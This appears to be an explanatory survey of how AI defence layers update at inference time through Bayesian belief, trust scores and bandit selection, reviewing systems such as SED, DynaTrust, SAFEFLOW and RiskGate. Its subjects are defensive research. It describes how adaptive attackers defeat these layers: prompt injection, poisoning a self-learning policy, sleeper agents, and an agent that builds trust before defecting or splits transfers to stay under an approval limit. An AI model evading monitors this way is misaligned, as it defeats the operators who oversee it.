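# Bayesian updating of AI defences at inference time, and how attackers can exploit it

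## What does it mean for a defence to update without retraining?

A large language model (LLM) is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. Companies use LLMs in chatbots and in agents, which are systems that read email, call software tools and edit files for a user. Many also add a defence layer, which is software that inspects the model's inputs, outputs or actions and allows, alters or blocks them. Llama Guard, for example, is a classifier from Meta that labels messages as safe or unsafe.

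The layer has to deal with two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user words a request to get an answer the model should refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads for the user, such as a web page, and the model carries them out as if the user had asked.

Most defence layers stay as they were on the day of release. Some newer ones change as attacks arrive, through inference-time updates. "Inference" is the field's word for running a trained model, and an inference-time update is a change in the defence layer's state during deployment that leaves all model weights as they were. Two lines are enough to write it down:

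> action = π(request, state)
>
> new state = U(state, request, action, feedback)

The function π chooses an action based on the request and the layer's stored state, and the function U updates that state afterwards. In a static defence the state never changes, so the same request is treated the same way every time, apart from randomness in the model. An updating defence can allow a request on Monday and block it on Tuesday because its state has changed, even though all the weights are the same.

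Either kind of defence can fail by letting an attack through or by blocking a legitimate request. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and the false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the defence blocks. Either rate alone is easy to bring to zero, by refusing everything or refusing nothing. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) therefore aims to minimise the share of harmful episodes while the agent keeps at least a fraction 1 − δ of the usefulness it had with no defence and no attack, where δ is the largest fractional loss of usefulness the operator will accept.

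Even a small false refusal rate can do more harm than it seems to, because legitimate requests usually far outnumber attacks. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email filter that catches 90% of phishing but wrongly flags 1% of legitimate email, which sends 500 legitimate emails to human analysts every day. If we assume, for illustration, that 100 phishing emails also arrive each day, the analysts must open 590 emails to find 90 attacks.

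Published attack success rates also need careful reading, because researchers define success differently. *Test-Time Immunization* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a jailbreak as successful whenever the reply does not begin with one of a list of refusal phrases, so even a harmless reply can count as a success. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) counts one success when any of up to 15 attempts works.

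### What can change while the weights stay put

The simplest state is a belief about whether this user or session is hostile, expressed as a probability. Suspicious messages raise the probability, and the layer grows stricter as it rises. The belief can also be written in words. *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable* (Singh, Pahuja and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that keeps a short summary of what has looked suspicious so far. The layer has five checkpoints between the user's query and the final answer. At each one, a frozen model reads the old summary and the new item, writes a new summary, and approves, cleans or refuses the item. The summary is meant to catch attacks spread over several items, each of which looks harmless alone.

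A defence can also update by moving its threshold. Many classifiers output a score, and the layer blocks whatever scores above a threshold, which the operator has to choose before any labelled traffic exists. In conformal calibration, the operator ranks the scores of held-out examples and picks a threshold that keeps the false-positive rate under a target. This works provided that future traffic resembles those examples, and attackers have an incentive to make it differ. In *ConformalGuard*, the conformal threshold stayed within a 1% target, while the other calibration methods missed it by about 1.2 percentage points on average.

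The evidence for moving the threshold during use is mixed. In the tool-call experiments of *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), violations under frozen thresholds grew as the traffic shifted, and with a very noisy detector, online recalibration cut them by about half. But a better-designed fixed rule can sometimes replace updating. When the researchers set a separate frozen threshold for each role, violations stayed within budget, at 0.5% to 1.0%, through all nine stages of one shifting sequence.

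An operator who runs several filters can instead keep the filters fixed and update the choice among them. The state is then a running score for each filter, and the filter that has done best recently gets more traffic.

Developers can also update a defence by editing the prompt, the standing text that a model reads before each conversation. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph telling the model to prefer the main task material when a later addendum contradicted it. Across six test scenarios, attacks succeeded in 110 of 270 trials without the paragraph and 70 of 270 with it. The benefit varied by scenario. When a forged note claimed new reviewer scores for a conference paper, successes fell from 13 of 45 to none, but when the model held another user's password, they stayed at 18 of 45. People wrote that paragraph, but a model can also write such revisions. *Beyond Handcrafted Security*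 (2026) uses one model call to revise only the prompt and another to revise only the gate, a set of rules that check a tool's name and arguments just before the tool runs. Both calls work from observed failures. Gate rules have the advantage of applying whatever the model has read.

Finally, the layer can keep a policy memory, a store of written rules distilled from past attacks and retrieved for later requests. Le and colleagues' system, SED, works this way. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) also uses a rule store, which supplies at most two rules at each step.

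### Three time scales and their feedback

Within a session, updates happen in seconds and the only evidence is the traffic: what the user wrote, what a tool returned, and which action the model proposed. The layer receives no confirmation of whether the user is hostile. Singh and colleagues' summary operates on this timescale and covers a single query.

Across sessions, the layer can learn from finished episodes, using labels from a judge. The judge, often a language model, labels a completed episode harmful or harmless. Le and colleagues state that a deployed system has no ground-truth labels of harm, only the judge's verdicts on the agent's own conduct. This is easy to forget when working with benchmarks, which do have such labels. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) points out that the released code for testing SED on AgentDojo, a benchmark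 of tool-using agents under prompt injection, used the benchmark's answer key to decide which episodes to learn from. When Noor and Jiang replaced the answer key with SED's own judge, the judge sometimes labelled legitimate but security-sensitive actions harmful.

A defence updates across deployments when an operator carries rules or prompts from one product to another, or ships a new product with a library already filled. Le and colleagues allow for such a library, but they started each benchmark run with an empty memory, so the runs measure only learning across sessions. Updates across deployments are the slowest kind, which leaves time for customer complaints and human review. These provide the best labels but also the fewest.

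So true labels are mostly missing, and the substitutes are least reliable where the defence most needs them. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), a classifier trained only on plainly worded prompts sorted 78.5% of such prompts correctly into 14 classes (one safe, 13 kinds of risk), but only 59.1% of prompts that hid their purpose. Large models make better judges. When Singh and colleagues checked 750 automated verdicts by hand, they agreed with more than 95% overall, but with only 85% for direct harmful queries, where some categories were a matter of opinion. There may be no correct verdict until somebody writes down a policy. As *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) puts it, LLM safety has no agreed formal definition, and in practice it means whatever the deployed classifier flags.

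Blocking also loses evidence, because nobody finds out what would have followed a refused request. SED stores only episodes that its judge labels harmful and discards benign and refused ones, so its memory grows when an attack succeeds or appears to, but keeps no record of false refusals. An operator who wants the system to detect its own excess caution has to collect evidence of those refusals elsewhere.

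### Where retraining begins

A defence can retrain a model while it is in use, so the timing of an update does not determine whether it counts as retraining. Yu and colleagues, for example, retrain the protected model itself while it is in service. When a detector spots a successful jailbreak, the system pairs the prompt with a refusal and trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, on such pairs. Against one attack that hides harmful text in images, the model needed fewer than ten examples, and no attack succeeded in the second half of the test sequence.

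Other systems retrain the guard and leave the protected model unchanged. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small classifier of 137 million parameters as the guard. A prompt that is statistically far from the classifier's training data triggers a LoRA update, and the guard reached its best performance on a new attack after a median of two update steps. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system at the security company Sangfor that retrains a guard of 1.7 billion parameters for each new threat. Each round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, and the system closed 14 of 15 new threat scenarios between April and June 2026.

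Ming and colleagues also argue, fairly, against leaving the weights alone. An attack in a truly new form matches none of the existing rules, and a memory of past attacks can't help until the attack has happened once. But retraining can miss attacks too. In their tests, AdaptiveGuard's trigger never fired on two kinds of misinformation that read like ordinary text, so it never adapted to them. Inference-time updates have the advantage that a written rule can take effect on the next request, and an operator can read it and delete it. Some retraining can be undone too, since Sangfor trains every version afresh from the base model and can drop a bad round. Sangfor also requires a person to confirm each threat before a round begins, partly to make the loop harder to poison, which means feeding it observations chosen to lead it to a wrong conclusion.

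### Why fixed defences lose ground

A static guard can fail against attacks that are merely newer than it is. Yang and colleagues gave Llama Guard 100 plainly harmful requests, and it caught 72%. When they disguised the same requests in three known ways, it caught 50%, 20% and 12%.

Defence is harder when the attacker adapts, changing its next attempt in response to what the defence did, instead of drawing from a fixed stock of attempts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Le and colleagues saw the same gap with a single guard and a single model. Llama Guard cut attack success from 25.9% to 2.8% on direct harmful requests, but only from 98.0% to 97.9% against AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attacker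 that refines its prompts from the replies.

*Adaptive Adversaries* measures how much an attacker gains by reacting to the defender. In each of its 21 scenarios, a defending model does a job, such as drafting support tickets or reviewing code, while the attacker controls part of the input. A check on the output determines whether the attack succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played attacker and defender, with five battles for every scenario and pairing, or 945 in all. Each battle ran for up to 15 rounds. The attacker kept its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and the scorer's feedback, while the defender began each round afresh. The table shows the share of battles the attacker had won by a given round.

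| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 defends | GPT-5.4 defends | Gemini 2.5 Pro defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The curve was still rising at round 15, where the researchers stopped to save on computing costs. (Jain and colleagues' abstract for the ICML 2026 conference gives slightly higher final figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.) In a one-round test, these models would have looked almost invulnerable.

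More rounds also give attackers more chances to win by luck, so the table alone does not show that they learned anything. A separate control does show learning. On three scenarios, with 15 attempts either way, attackers who could see their own history won 13 of 36 battles, and those who could not see it won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender had approved code that the attacker had repaired, but 11 against none is still a large difference.

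Jain and colleagues tested the simplest form of defender memory, letting the defender keep the earlier dialogue. Attack success fell from 31 of 54 battles to 17, but 12 of the 14 battles saved came from a single scenario, in which the defender extracts action items from meeting notes. The forged reviewer scores worked exactly as often as before. The result also depended on the attacker's instructions. When these were written for a defender that remembers, the attacker won 2 of 54 battles against a defender without memory and 8 of 54 against one with it. Those counts are small, and the instructions seem to have made the attacker weaker overall, but the results give no reason to think that memory helps the defence in every case.

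A learning-aware attacker is an adaptive attacker that also knows that the defence updates and chooses its behaviour to steer those updates. This knowledge is useless against a static defence, which has no updates to steer. Noor and Jiang needed only one successful prompt injection to make SED refuse legitimate requests from its own users. SED correctly recognised the attack, but the rule it wrote in response was far too broad.

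## How does Bayes' rule turn observed attacks into a different response?

SED inferred too much from one attack. When a layer's state is a probability, Bayes' rule gives the exact amount that an attack should change it. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4.

Let H mean that a session is hostile, B that it is benign, and F that a detector has just flagged a turn (one message and the reply to it). Bayes' rule then gives two equations:

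> P(H | F) = P(F | H) · P(H) / P(F)
>
> P(B | F) = P(F | B) · P(B) / P(F)

Dividing the first by the second removes P(F), the overall frequency of flags, and leaves

> posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the flag, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio, P(F | H) / P(F | B), is how many times more probable a flag is in a hostile session than in a benign one.

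### Adding up the flags

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of sessions are hostile, and that a detector flags 60% of hostile turns and 5% of benign ones. The prior odds that a session is hostile are 1 to 99, and the likelihood ratio of a flag is 60/5, or 12, so each flag multiplies the odds by 12.

| Flags in a row | Odds of hostile to benign | Probability that the session is hostile |
|---|---|---|
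| 0 | 1 : 99 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 12 : 99 | 10.8% |
| 2 | 144 : 99 | 59.3% |
| 3 | 1,728 : 99 | 94.6% |

A session flagged on its first turn is still probably benign. Out of 10,000 sessions, 100 are hostile, and the detector flags the first turn in 60 of them. It also flags the first turn in 495 of the 9,900 benign sessions. So only 60 of the 555 flagged sessions are hostile, which is fewer than many people expect.

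Turns without a flag are evidence too. The detector leaves 40% of hostile turns and 95% of benign ones unflagged, so an unflagged turn multiplies the odds by 40/95, or about 0.42, and three unflagged turns roughly cancel one flag. The probability is 20.5% after two flags in the first four turns, but only 9.8% after two flags in the first five.

The answer also depends heavily on the prior, which the operator rarely knows well. If only one session in 1,000 is hostile, two flags in a row give a 12.6% probability that the session is hostile, instead of 59%. The share of hostile sessions can rise suddenly when somebody publishes a new jailbreak, and the layer's prior will then be too low until the operator revises it.

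### How sure the layer must be before it blocks

A probability does not settle what to do, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Suppose that a missed attack costs four times as much as a false block. If p is the probability that the session is hostile, allowing it has an expected cost of 4p and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Blocking is cheaper when 4p exceeds 1 − p, which means when p exceeds 20%. In general, the layer should block when

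> p > cost of a false block / (cost of a false block + cost of a missed attack)

In the example, the layer allows the session after one flag, when the probability of an attack is 10.8%, and blocks it after two, when the probability is 59.3%. If a missed attack did more than 8.25 times as much harm as a false block, one flag would be enough to block the session. An operator can therefore keep one probability estimate per session and apply different thresholds to different actions, with a low one for sending money and a high one for reading a calendar.

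The rewards used to train published systems do not always match the systems' stated aims. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) describes RiskGate, a monitor for agents that carry out tasks such as bank transfers. RiskGate learns from a table of rewards: 1.5 for a correct block, 0.5 for a correct approval, −1 for a missed anomaly and −2 for a false block. With these rewards, blocking has the higher expected reward only when the probability of an anomaly is above 50%. Yet Marín and Chaudhary justify the numbers by arguing that missed fraud costs vastly more than blocking a legitimate transaction. If so, the threshold for blocking should be far lower.

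### What correlated flags do to the result

Multiplying by 12 each time is correct only if the flags are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the session is hostile, a flag on one turn doesn't change the probability of a flag on the next.

Flags in real conversations are often not independent. A nurse who asks about lethal doses of a drug may trigger the detector, and her next question will probably be about the same drug. Suppose that after one flag, the detector flags the next turn 50% of the time in a benign session and 80% in a hostile one. The second flag then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, and the probability that the session is hostile rises from 10.8% to 16.2%, still below the threshold. If the same pattern holds for the third turn, the probability after three flags is 23.7%. A layer that treated the flags as independent would calculate 94.6%.

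Out of 10,000 sessions, about 25 benign ones would start with two flags if the flags were independent, but about 248 do because the flags are correlated. The layer blocks all of them, so about ten times as many innocent users lose their session within two turns. To avoid this, an operator can measure the likelihood ratio of whole patterns of flags in labelled sessions, or count repeated flags on one topic only once. Adding a second detector that works differently would also help, since its flags would carry more new information than another flag from the first.

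The 60% is also uncertain because it describes past attackers, and disguised requests can be much harder to catch, as Yang and colleagues found with Llama Guard. If the detector in our example caught only 12% of hostile turns and still flagged 5% of benign ones, the true likelihood ratio would be 2.4, and the probability of an attack after two flags would be 5.5%. A layer that still multiplied the odds by 12 for each flag would apply Bayes' rule correctly but overestimate that probability, because its ratio would be out of date.

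### When an innocent session turns hostile

So far the session has been either hostile or benign from start to finish. For an agent that reads web pages this is unrealistic, because a prompt injection can turn an innocent session hostile halfway through. The standard model for this situation is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a hidden state that can change at every step, actions that may affect the state, and observations that give imperfect evidence about it. The belief b assigns a probability to each possible state, and the layer updates it in two stages:

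> predict: b⁻(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)
>
> correct: b⁺(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · b⁻(s′)

T is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and O is the probability of observation o in the new state. The first line allows for the possibility that the state has changed since the last observation, and the second is Bayes' rule again. The sign ∝ means that the layer rescales the results to add up to 1.

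In a two-state model, a benign session becomes hostile between one turn and the next with probability h, and a hostile session never becomes benign. The prediction step therefore changes the odds that the session is hostile to (odds + h) / (1 − h). The next observation multiplies the new odds by its likelihood ratio, as before.

This small addition matters most after a long quiet stretch. Suppose the first 20 turns of a session are clean. If the layer assumes the state can't change, its probability of hostility falls to about three in ten billion, and it takes nine flags in a row to get back above 20%. If the layer assumes a 1% chance of a hijack between turns, the probability never falls below about 0.7%. The first flag then raises it to 17% and the second to 73%, so the layer still blocks after two flags. A layer that assumes a fixed state barely responds to new flags after a long clean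 stretch, which is dangerous if the agent then opens a malicious page.

Actions matter in a POMDP in ways that the 20% threshold ignores. Asking a user to confirm a payment on a second device costs little and produces strong evidence, so it may be the best response at 11%, when the layer can't yet justify a block. Finding the best plan means comparing sequences of actions and observations, and the number of sequences grows rapidly with the length of the session. The published systems discussed below avoid this calculation and compare a score with a threshold. (The written summary in Singh and colleagues' layer is further still from the mathematics.)

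### Trust built up over many checks

An operator who deals with the same agent for weeks may care more about how often it behaves well than about whether it is hostile right now. The unknown is then ρ, the probability that the agent passes a check. Bayes' rule still applies, but over a range of hypotheses, one for each value of ρ between 0 and 1, instead of just two.

The belief is usually expressed as a Beta distribution, whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. Its density is proportional to ρ^(a−1) · (1−ρ)^(b−1). If the agent passes s checks and fails f, the probability of that record is proportional to ρ^s · (1−ρ)^f. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is another Beta distribution, and the layer can update its belief just by adding the number of passes to a and the number of failures to b. Its best single estimate of ρ is the posterior mean, a / (a + b), using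 the updated values. Starting from a = b = 1, which treats every rate as equally likely, nine passes and one failure give 10/12, or 0.83.

Plain counting has an obvious weakness if the agent can change, because old successes never lose their value. Many systems also want a failure to count for more than a success. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, make both changes:

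> after a pass: a ← γa + 1, b ← γb
>
> after a failure: a ← γa, b ← γb + ω

The forgetting factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of old evidence at each step. At 0.985, the value used in the simulation, the total weight of evidence never exceeds that of about 67 fresh checks. The failure weight ω is 3, so each failure counts three times.

If the agent's true success rate stays at ρ, the score settles at a value that we can calculate. On average a shrinks by a factor of γ and grows by ρ at each step, so it stops changing at ρ / (1 − γ). In the same way, b stops at ω(1 − ρ) / (1 − γ). The factor 1 − γ cancels, and the long-run score is

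> ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ))

With a success rate of 0.9 and a failure weight of 3, the score settles at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. With a success rate of 0.3, it settles at 0.125. The forgetting factor affects how quickly the score gets there and how much it fluctuates, but not the value it settles around.

A layer that compares one trust score with one threshold gets nothing from the failure weight that it could not get from a higher threshold. Nipu and colleagues say that the weight makes trust fall faster than it rises, which is true of the score. But the weight multiplies every failure equally, so b is always three times what it would otherwise be, apart from the starting values. A threshold of 0.55 on the weighted score therefore accepts the same agents as a threshold of 0.79 on the plain one. The weight also makes the score easy to misread, because an operator who sees 0.75 may conclude that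 the agent fails a quarter of its checks when it fails a tenth. The session example instead put the costs into the threshold, so the probability kept its ordinary meaning.

### What the scores control

*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that restricts which data an agent may read or act on. The system gives every user, model and outside tool a numbered trust level, with 0 as the most trusted. To be considered for promotion by one level, each needs a Beta score above 0.98 over its last 100 operations. Like a forgetting factor, this window limits the influence of old evidence, but it drops each result all at once when it is 100 operations old.

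The score starts from a = b = 1, and operations on more sensitive data count for more. If every operation counted as 1, a model could commit one violation in its last 100 operations and still qualify for promotion, with a score of 100/102, or 0.9804. Two violations would lower the score to 0.971, below the required 0.98. If every operation counted for less than 0.48, even 100 flawless operations would not reach 0.98, so the choice of weights can make promotion impossible. Demotion is immediate and involves no statistics. After a violation, a separate language model called the verifier moves the offending model to a level where it can no longer see the kind of data it misused. Treating the two decisions differently makes sense because giving an untrustworthy model more access usually does more harm than withholding access from a good one for a while.

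*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses trust scores to decide which language-model agents may stay in a team. It is designed to stop sleeper agents, which behave well until a trigger makes them malicious. When one agent sends an instruction to another, a small language model screens it. Doubtful cases go to a jury of other agents, whose votes count in proportion to each juror's trust score and stated confidence. A safe instruction adds to the sender's *a*, and an unsafe one adds a much larger amount to its *b*. If the sender's trust score falls below 0.3, the system cuts it off and replaces it with a clean copy.

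Trust fell slowly in Li and colleagues' case study, although they say a single malicious act can make it collapse. Over 100 turns that included 20 attacks, the agent's score dropped at turns 7 and 34 but partly recovered each time. DynaTrust removed the agent only at turn 69, when its score reached 0.226. Until then, the screening model and jury could still block individual instructions. Such delays are likely because the update rule has no forgetting factor, so good behaviour counts forever. With a failure weight of 10, for example, an agent that has sent 60 safe instructions has to send about 14 unsafe ones before its score reaches 0.3. An attacker who knows the rule can send safe instructions first to build up trust.

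For behaviour with more than two possible outcomes, RiskGate uses a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to any number of categories. In one example, an agent has made 70 balance enquiries, 20 transfers and 10 account changes. RiskGate adds 1 to each count and divides by the new total of 103, which gives a profile of normal behaviour of 68.9%, 20.4% and 10.7%. It then compares recent behaviour with this profile and blocks when the difference passes a threshold.

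RiskGate keeps separate profiles for different groups of activity. A new group has little data of its own, so its profile mixes the group's own record with the overall record. For transactions, the two have equal weight when the group has 500 observations, and the group's own record counts for more after that. This limits how much a few unusual events can distort a new profile, but it also makes a group with different habits look abnormal at first.

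### Does the score itself help?

DynaTrust has the most useful evidence because Li and colleagues tested the system with and without the trust updates. They tried four frameworks for building teams of agents, each with five language models, on a mixture of programming tasks and attacks. Averaged over the 20 combinations, the trust updates raised the share of attacks stopped from about 80% to 92% and cut the share of legitimate tasks wrongly flagged from 6.6% to 2.4%. Both measures improved in every combination.

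The same tests suggest that waiting before isolating a suspect agent has some benefit. Li and colleagues also ran a version that isolated an agent after its first failed check. It stopped 94.8% of attacks, slightly more than DynaTrust's 92.4%, but the teams completed only 66.5% of legitimate tasks, compared with 84.9% under DynaTrust and 85.4% with no defence. However, the sleeper agents in these tests followed preset triggers and did not try to manage their scores.

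SAFEFLOW's results look stronger but are weaker evidence about the effect of its trust score. In 332 scenarios with misleading screens and pop-ups, ten models took unsafe actions between 56% and 79% of the time without SAFEFLOW, and never with it. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, it refused all 440 tasks. But SAFEFLOW also has the verifier, fixed rules about data access and a log used to check each step against the user's task, and no experiment removes only the trust score. Each of the 332 scenarios is also self-contained, with one image and one instruction. It is therefore unclear whether a score based on 100 past operations affected the results, since the fixed rules and the verifier could have produced them without it.

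In Trust-Gated Capability Control, Nipu and colleagues tested a controller on a single numerically simulated agent, without running a language model. The controller keeps five scores, including one for the accuracy of the agent's claims and one for whether it stays within its role, and combines them so that the lowest counts most. The agent passed about 90% of its checks until step 80, then failed 70% of the accuracy checks while still seeming cooperative. Over 400 runs, the controller withdrew the agent's riskiest permissions an average of 3.1 steps after this change.

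That is faster than the accuracy score alone would allow. By a rough calculation from the same equations, that score takes about ten steps to fall from around 0.75 to the threshold of 0.55. The combined score must therefore have been close to the threshold before the compromise, which suggests that honest agents might sometimes lose permissions after a few unlucky checks. The results don't show how often this happens. The simulation also assumes that at least one check can detect the compromise, and a real attacker would look for a way to pass all five.

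Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that they did not measure RiskGate's detection rates or false alarms. Instead, they worked through two attacks on paper. In one, an agent makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each just below the $5,000 at which a second person must approve. After four transfers, the profile shows a difference from normal behaviour of only 0.002 bits, well below the threshold of 0.085. A fixed rule that looks for repeated payments to one destination stops the fifth transfer. Bayesian updating could not have revealed the pattern, because the profile counts types of action and ignores amounts and recipients.

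### A score that is Bayesian only in name

Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, describes a shared memory for AI agents that protects itself with what the paper calls Bayesian trust scoring. An agent whose score falls below 0.3 loses the right to write or delete memories. Every agent starts at 1, and each event changes the score by

> δ / (1 + 0.01n)

where n is the number of earlier events and δ is a fixed amount. A consistent write has a δ of 0.01, for example, and flagged content has a δ of −0.03.

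This formula has no likelihood, an estimate of how probable an event is for a trustworthy agent or for a malicious one. Flagged content lowers the score by the same amount whether the detector is wrong once in 1,000 times or half the time. Halving the detector's false alarms would double the effect of a flag in the session example, but would not change it in SuperLocalMemory. A designer may still prefer a simple points system because it is easy to explain, but its score isn't a probability, so the calculation that produced the 20% threshold doesn't apply to it.

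The formula also reacts slowly. A new agent can submit about 27 pieces of flagged content before its score drops below 0.3. An agent with a history of 100 ordinary events can submit about 53, assuming the score can't go above 1.

Yet the experiments in the same paper use a different rule, the posterior mean of a Beta distribution that starts from a = 2 and b = 1. Under this rule, agents that wrote false memories from the start ended at 0.048, while well-behaved agents ended at 0.946. Agents that behaved well for 100 operations and then wrote contradictory memories for another 100 ended at 0.249. Counting each operation once would have given about 0.50, so the test must have given bad operations roughly three times the weight of good ones. At that weight, such an agent could write more than 70 bad memories before losing access. Bhardwaj's results are therefore evidence about a weighted Beta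 score and don't test the points formula.

### Choosing among defences from a posterior

The methods so far use a belief about a user or an agent. An operator can also hold beliefs about how well its defences work, and use those beliefs to choose among several filters. If the operator always picks the filter with the best record, a good filter that performed badly by chance in its first few trials may never be used again.

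Thompson sampling, which the statistician William Thompson proposed in 1933, deals with this by making the choice partly random. The layer keeps a Beta distribution for each filter's success rate. For each request, it draws one random number from each distribution, uses the filter with the highest draw, and updates that filter's distribution with the result. The probability of choosing a filter therefore equals the probability, under the current distributions, that it has the highest success rate.

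Suppose filter A has been right 8 times and wrong twice, and filter B has been right once and wrong once. If both start from a = b = 1, their posterior means are 0.75 and 0.5. B's distribution is much wider, so its draw still exceeds A's about 18% of the time, and B gets that share of the requests. If B reaches five right and five wrong while A's record stays the same, B's mean is still 0.5, but its share falls to about 9%. The layer explores less as it becomes more certain. If the attacks change over time, a forgetting factor can widen the distributions again and restore exploration.

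None of the five systems uses Thompson sampling, though five is too few to rule out that another defence does. RiskGate comes closest, since it learns which of seven or eight thresholds to use for its comparison with normal behaviour, but it does so with discounted UCB1. This method scores each threshold by its average reward, with older rewards counting for less, plus a bonus that is larger for thresholds tried less often, and picks the highest score. It needs no posterior. Its choice also involves no chance, so anyone who knows the reward history can work out which threshold comes next. A Thompson sampler's choice would still be partly unpredictable given the same history.

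To learn, both methods need feedback on whether each decision was right. For RiskGate, Marín and Chaudhary expect that feedback to come from fraud investigations and analysts' reviews, hours to months after the decision.

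## Can a language model do the belief updating itself?

The session example applied Bayes' rule to only two hypotheses, using one detector with known error rates. An agent that answers questions from a company's files has a far larger hidden state. If its library holds 40 documents and each may be clean or poisoned, there are about a trillion combinations, and the exact POMDP update has to sum over all of them after every observation. Including the condition of each tool and the attacker's strategy multiplies that number further.

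Nobody knows the likelihoods either, so more computing power would not be enough. To update on a suspicious paragraph, the layer would need the probability of finding that paragraph in a poisoned document and in a clean one. *PABU* (2026), which describes agents that keep short written beliefs, starts from the same difficulty. A summary that preserves everything relevant to the next decision exists in principle, but nobody knows how to compute it.

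Singh and colleagues therefore leave the update to a language model. Their system, MMA-RAG-T, protects agents that look up documents before answering, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A frozen copy of GPT-4o, which they call the trust agent, replaces the exact recursion with

> new summary = f(old summary, new item)

where f is a single call to the model.

### How suspicion passes from one checkpoint to the next

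Singh and colleagues divide the work at each checkpoint into four steps: observe, infer, decide and act. In the second step, the trust agent rewrites the summary and gives the item a risk score between 0 and 1. It bases its decision on this score.

Suppose a user asks for an overview of supplier contracts. The trust agent finds nothing wrong with the question or the agent's plan to search the contract folder. One of the retrieved documents contains a sentence addressed to AI systems, so the trust agent removes it and notes this in the summary. If the draft answer then gives new bank details for a supplier, the note is a reason to refuse a draft that might otherwise have passed.

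The trust agent could reread the full log at every checkpoint instead of relying on summaries, but the amount of reading would grow quickly. Over five checkpoints it would read 15 items (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5), compared with five items and some short summaries. However, each query starts with an empty summary, so if an attacker spreads an attack over several queries, the trust agent won't remember the earlier ones.

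### When memory and extra checks help

Singh and colleagues prove two propositions about this design. The first is that the best policy with memory is at least as good as the best policy without it, since a policy can always ignore its memory. The policy with memory is strictly better when two histories end in the same observation but justify different beliefs. For example, a policy without memory has to treat the draft with new bank details the same way whether or not an earlier document contained hidden instructions.

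This compares the best possible policies, so it doesn't guarantee that a real model will keep useful notes. *ABBEL* (2025) tested agents that relied on written beliefs in games such as Wordle and Mastermind. The agents sometimes drew a wrong conclusion and carried it forward until an observation contradicted it, wasting turns. Agents with the full history could catch such errors earlier. A defence that has wrongly approved a payment may have no later turn to correct the mistake.

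The second proposition concerns repeated checks. If a detector catches 40% of attacks, five independent checks would catch 92%. But if the detector gets essentially the same input each time, it misses the same attacks, and five checks still catch 40%. Memory can help later checks catch attacks that earlier ones missed, because a weak sign at one checkpoint makes the trust agent stricter at the next.

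To test the propositions, Singh and colleagues ran reduced versions of the system against poisoned documents.

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 76.5% |
| Five checkpoints without memory | 56.7% |
| Final checkpoint only, with memory | 43.9% |
| Five checkpoints with memory | 30.3% |

Adding memory to the five checkpoints lowered attack success by 26.4 percentage points. Using five checkpoints instead of one, with memory in both cases, lowered it by 13.6 points.

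The first figure is good evidence that memory helps, but no version kept the full log, so the test can't show whether a summary is better or worse than the log itself. The evidence about repeated checks is weaker because Singh and colleagues never ran a single final check without memory. They assumed that it would let through 56.7% of attacks, the same as five checks without memory, because the second proposition predicts this when all the checks see the same thing. But the checkpoints in MMA-RAG-T see different things, since one reads the poisoned document and another reads the draft answer. The claim that memory and extra checkpoints reinforce each other also depends on the assumed figure, and would be false if the true figure were above 70.3%.

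It is also unclear what notes a single checkpoint had available. The summary starts empty, so the final check should have had nothing to read, unless the trust agent also read the earlier items without acting on them. The full system let through 30.3% of attacks in this test but only 15.7% in the main test of poisoned documents, although the undefended rate was the same in both. Singh and colleagues don't explain this 14.6-point gap, which is larger than the 13.6 points they attribute to the extra checkpoints.

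### Results on 43,774 attacks

The main test used 43,774 attacks from ART-SafeBench, a collection that three of the researchers had built earlier. GPT-4o served as both the protected agent and the trust agent.

| Attack | No defence | With trust agent | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 76.5% | 15.7% | 4.87-fold |
| Text in images, extracted by software | 22.3% | 2.0% | 11.15-fold |
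| Text in images, read by the model itself | 10.1% | 5.5% | 1.84-fold |
| Direct harmful queries | 59.0% | 4.1% | 14.39-fold |
| Tool switching | 82.1% | 63.5% | 1.29-fold |
| Corrupting the agent's reasoning over several turns | 48.5% | 8.9% | 5.45-fold |

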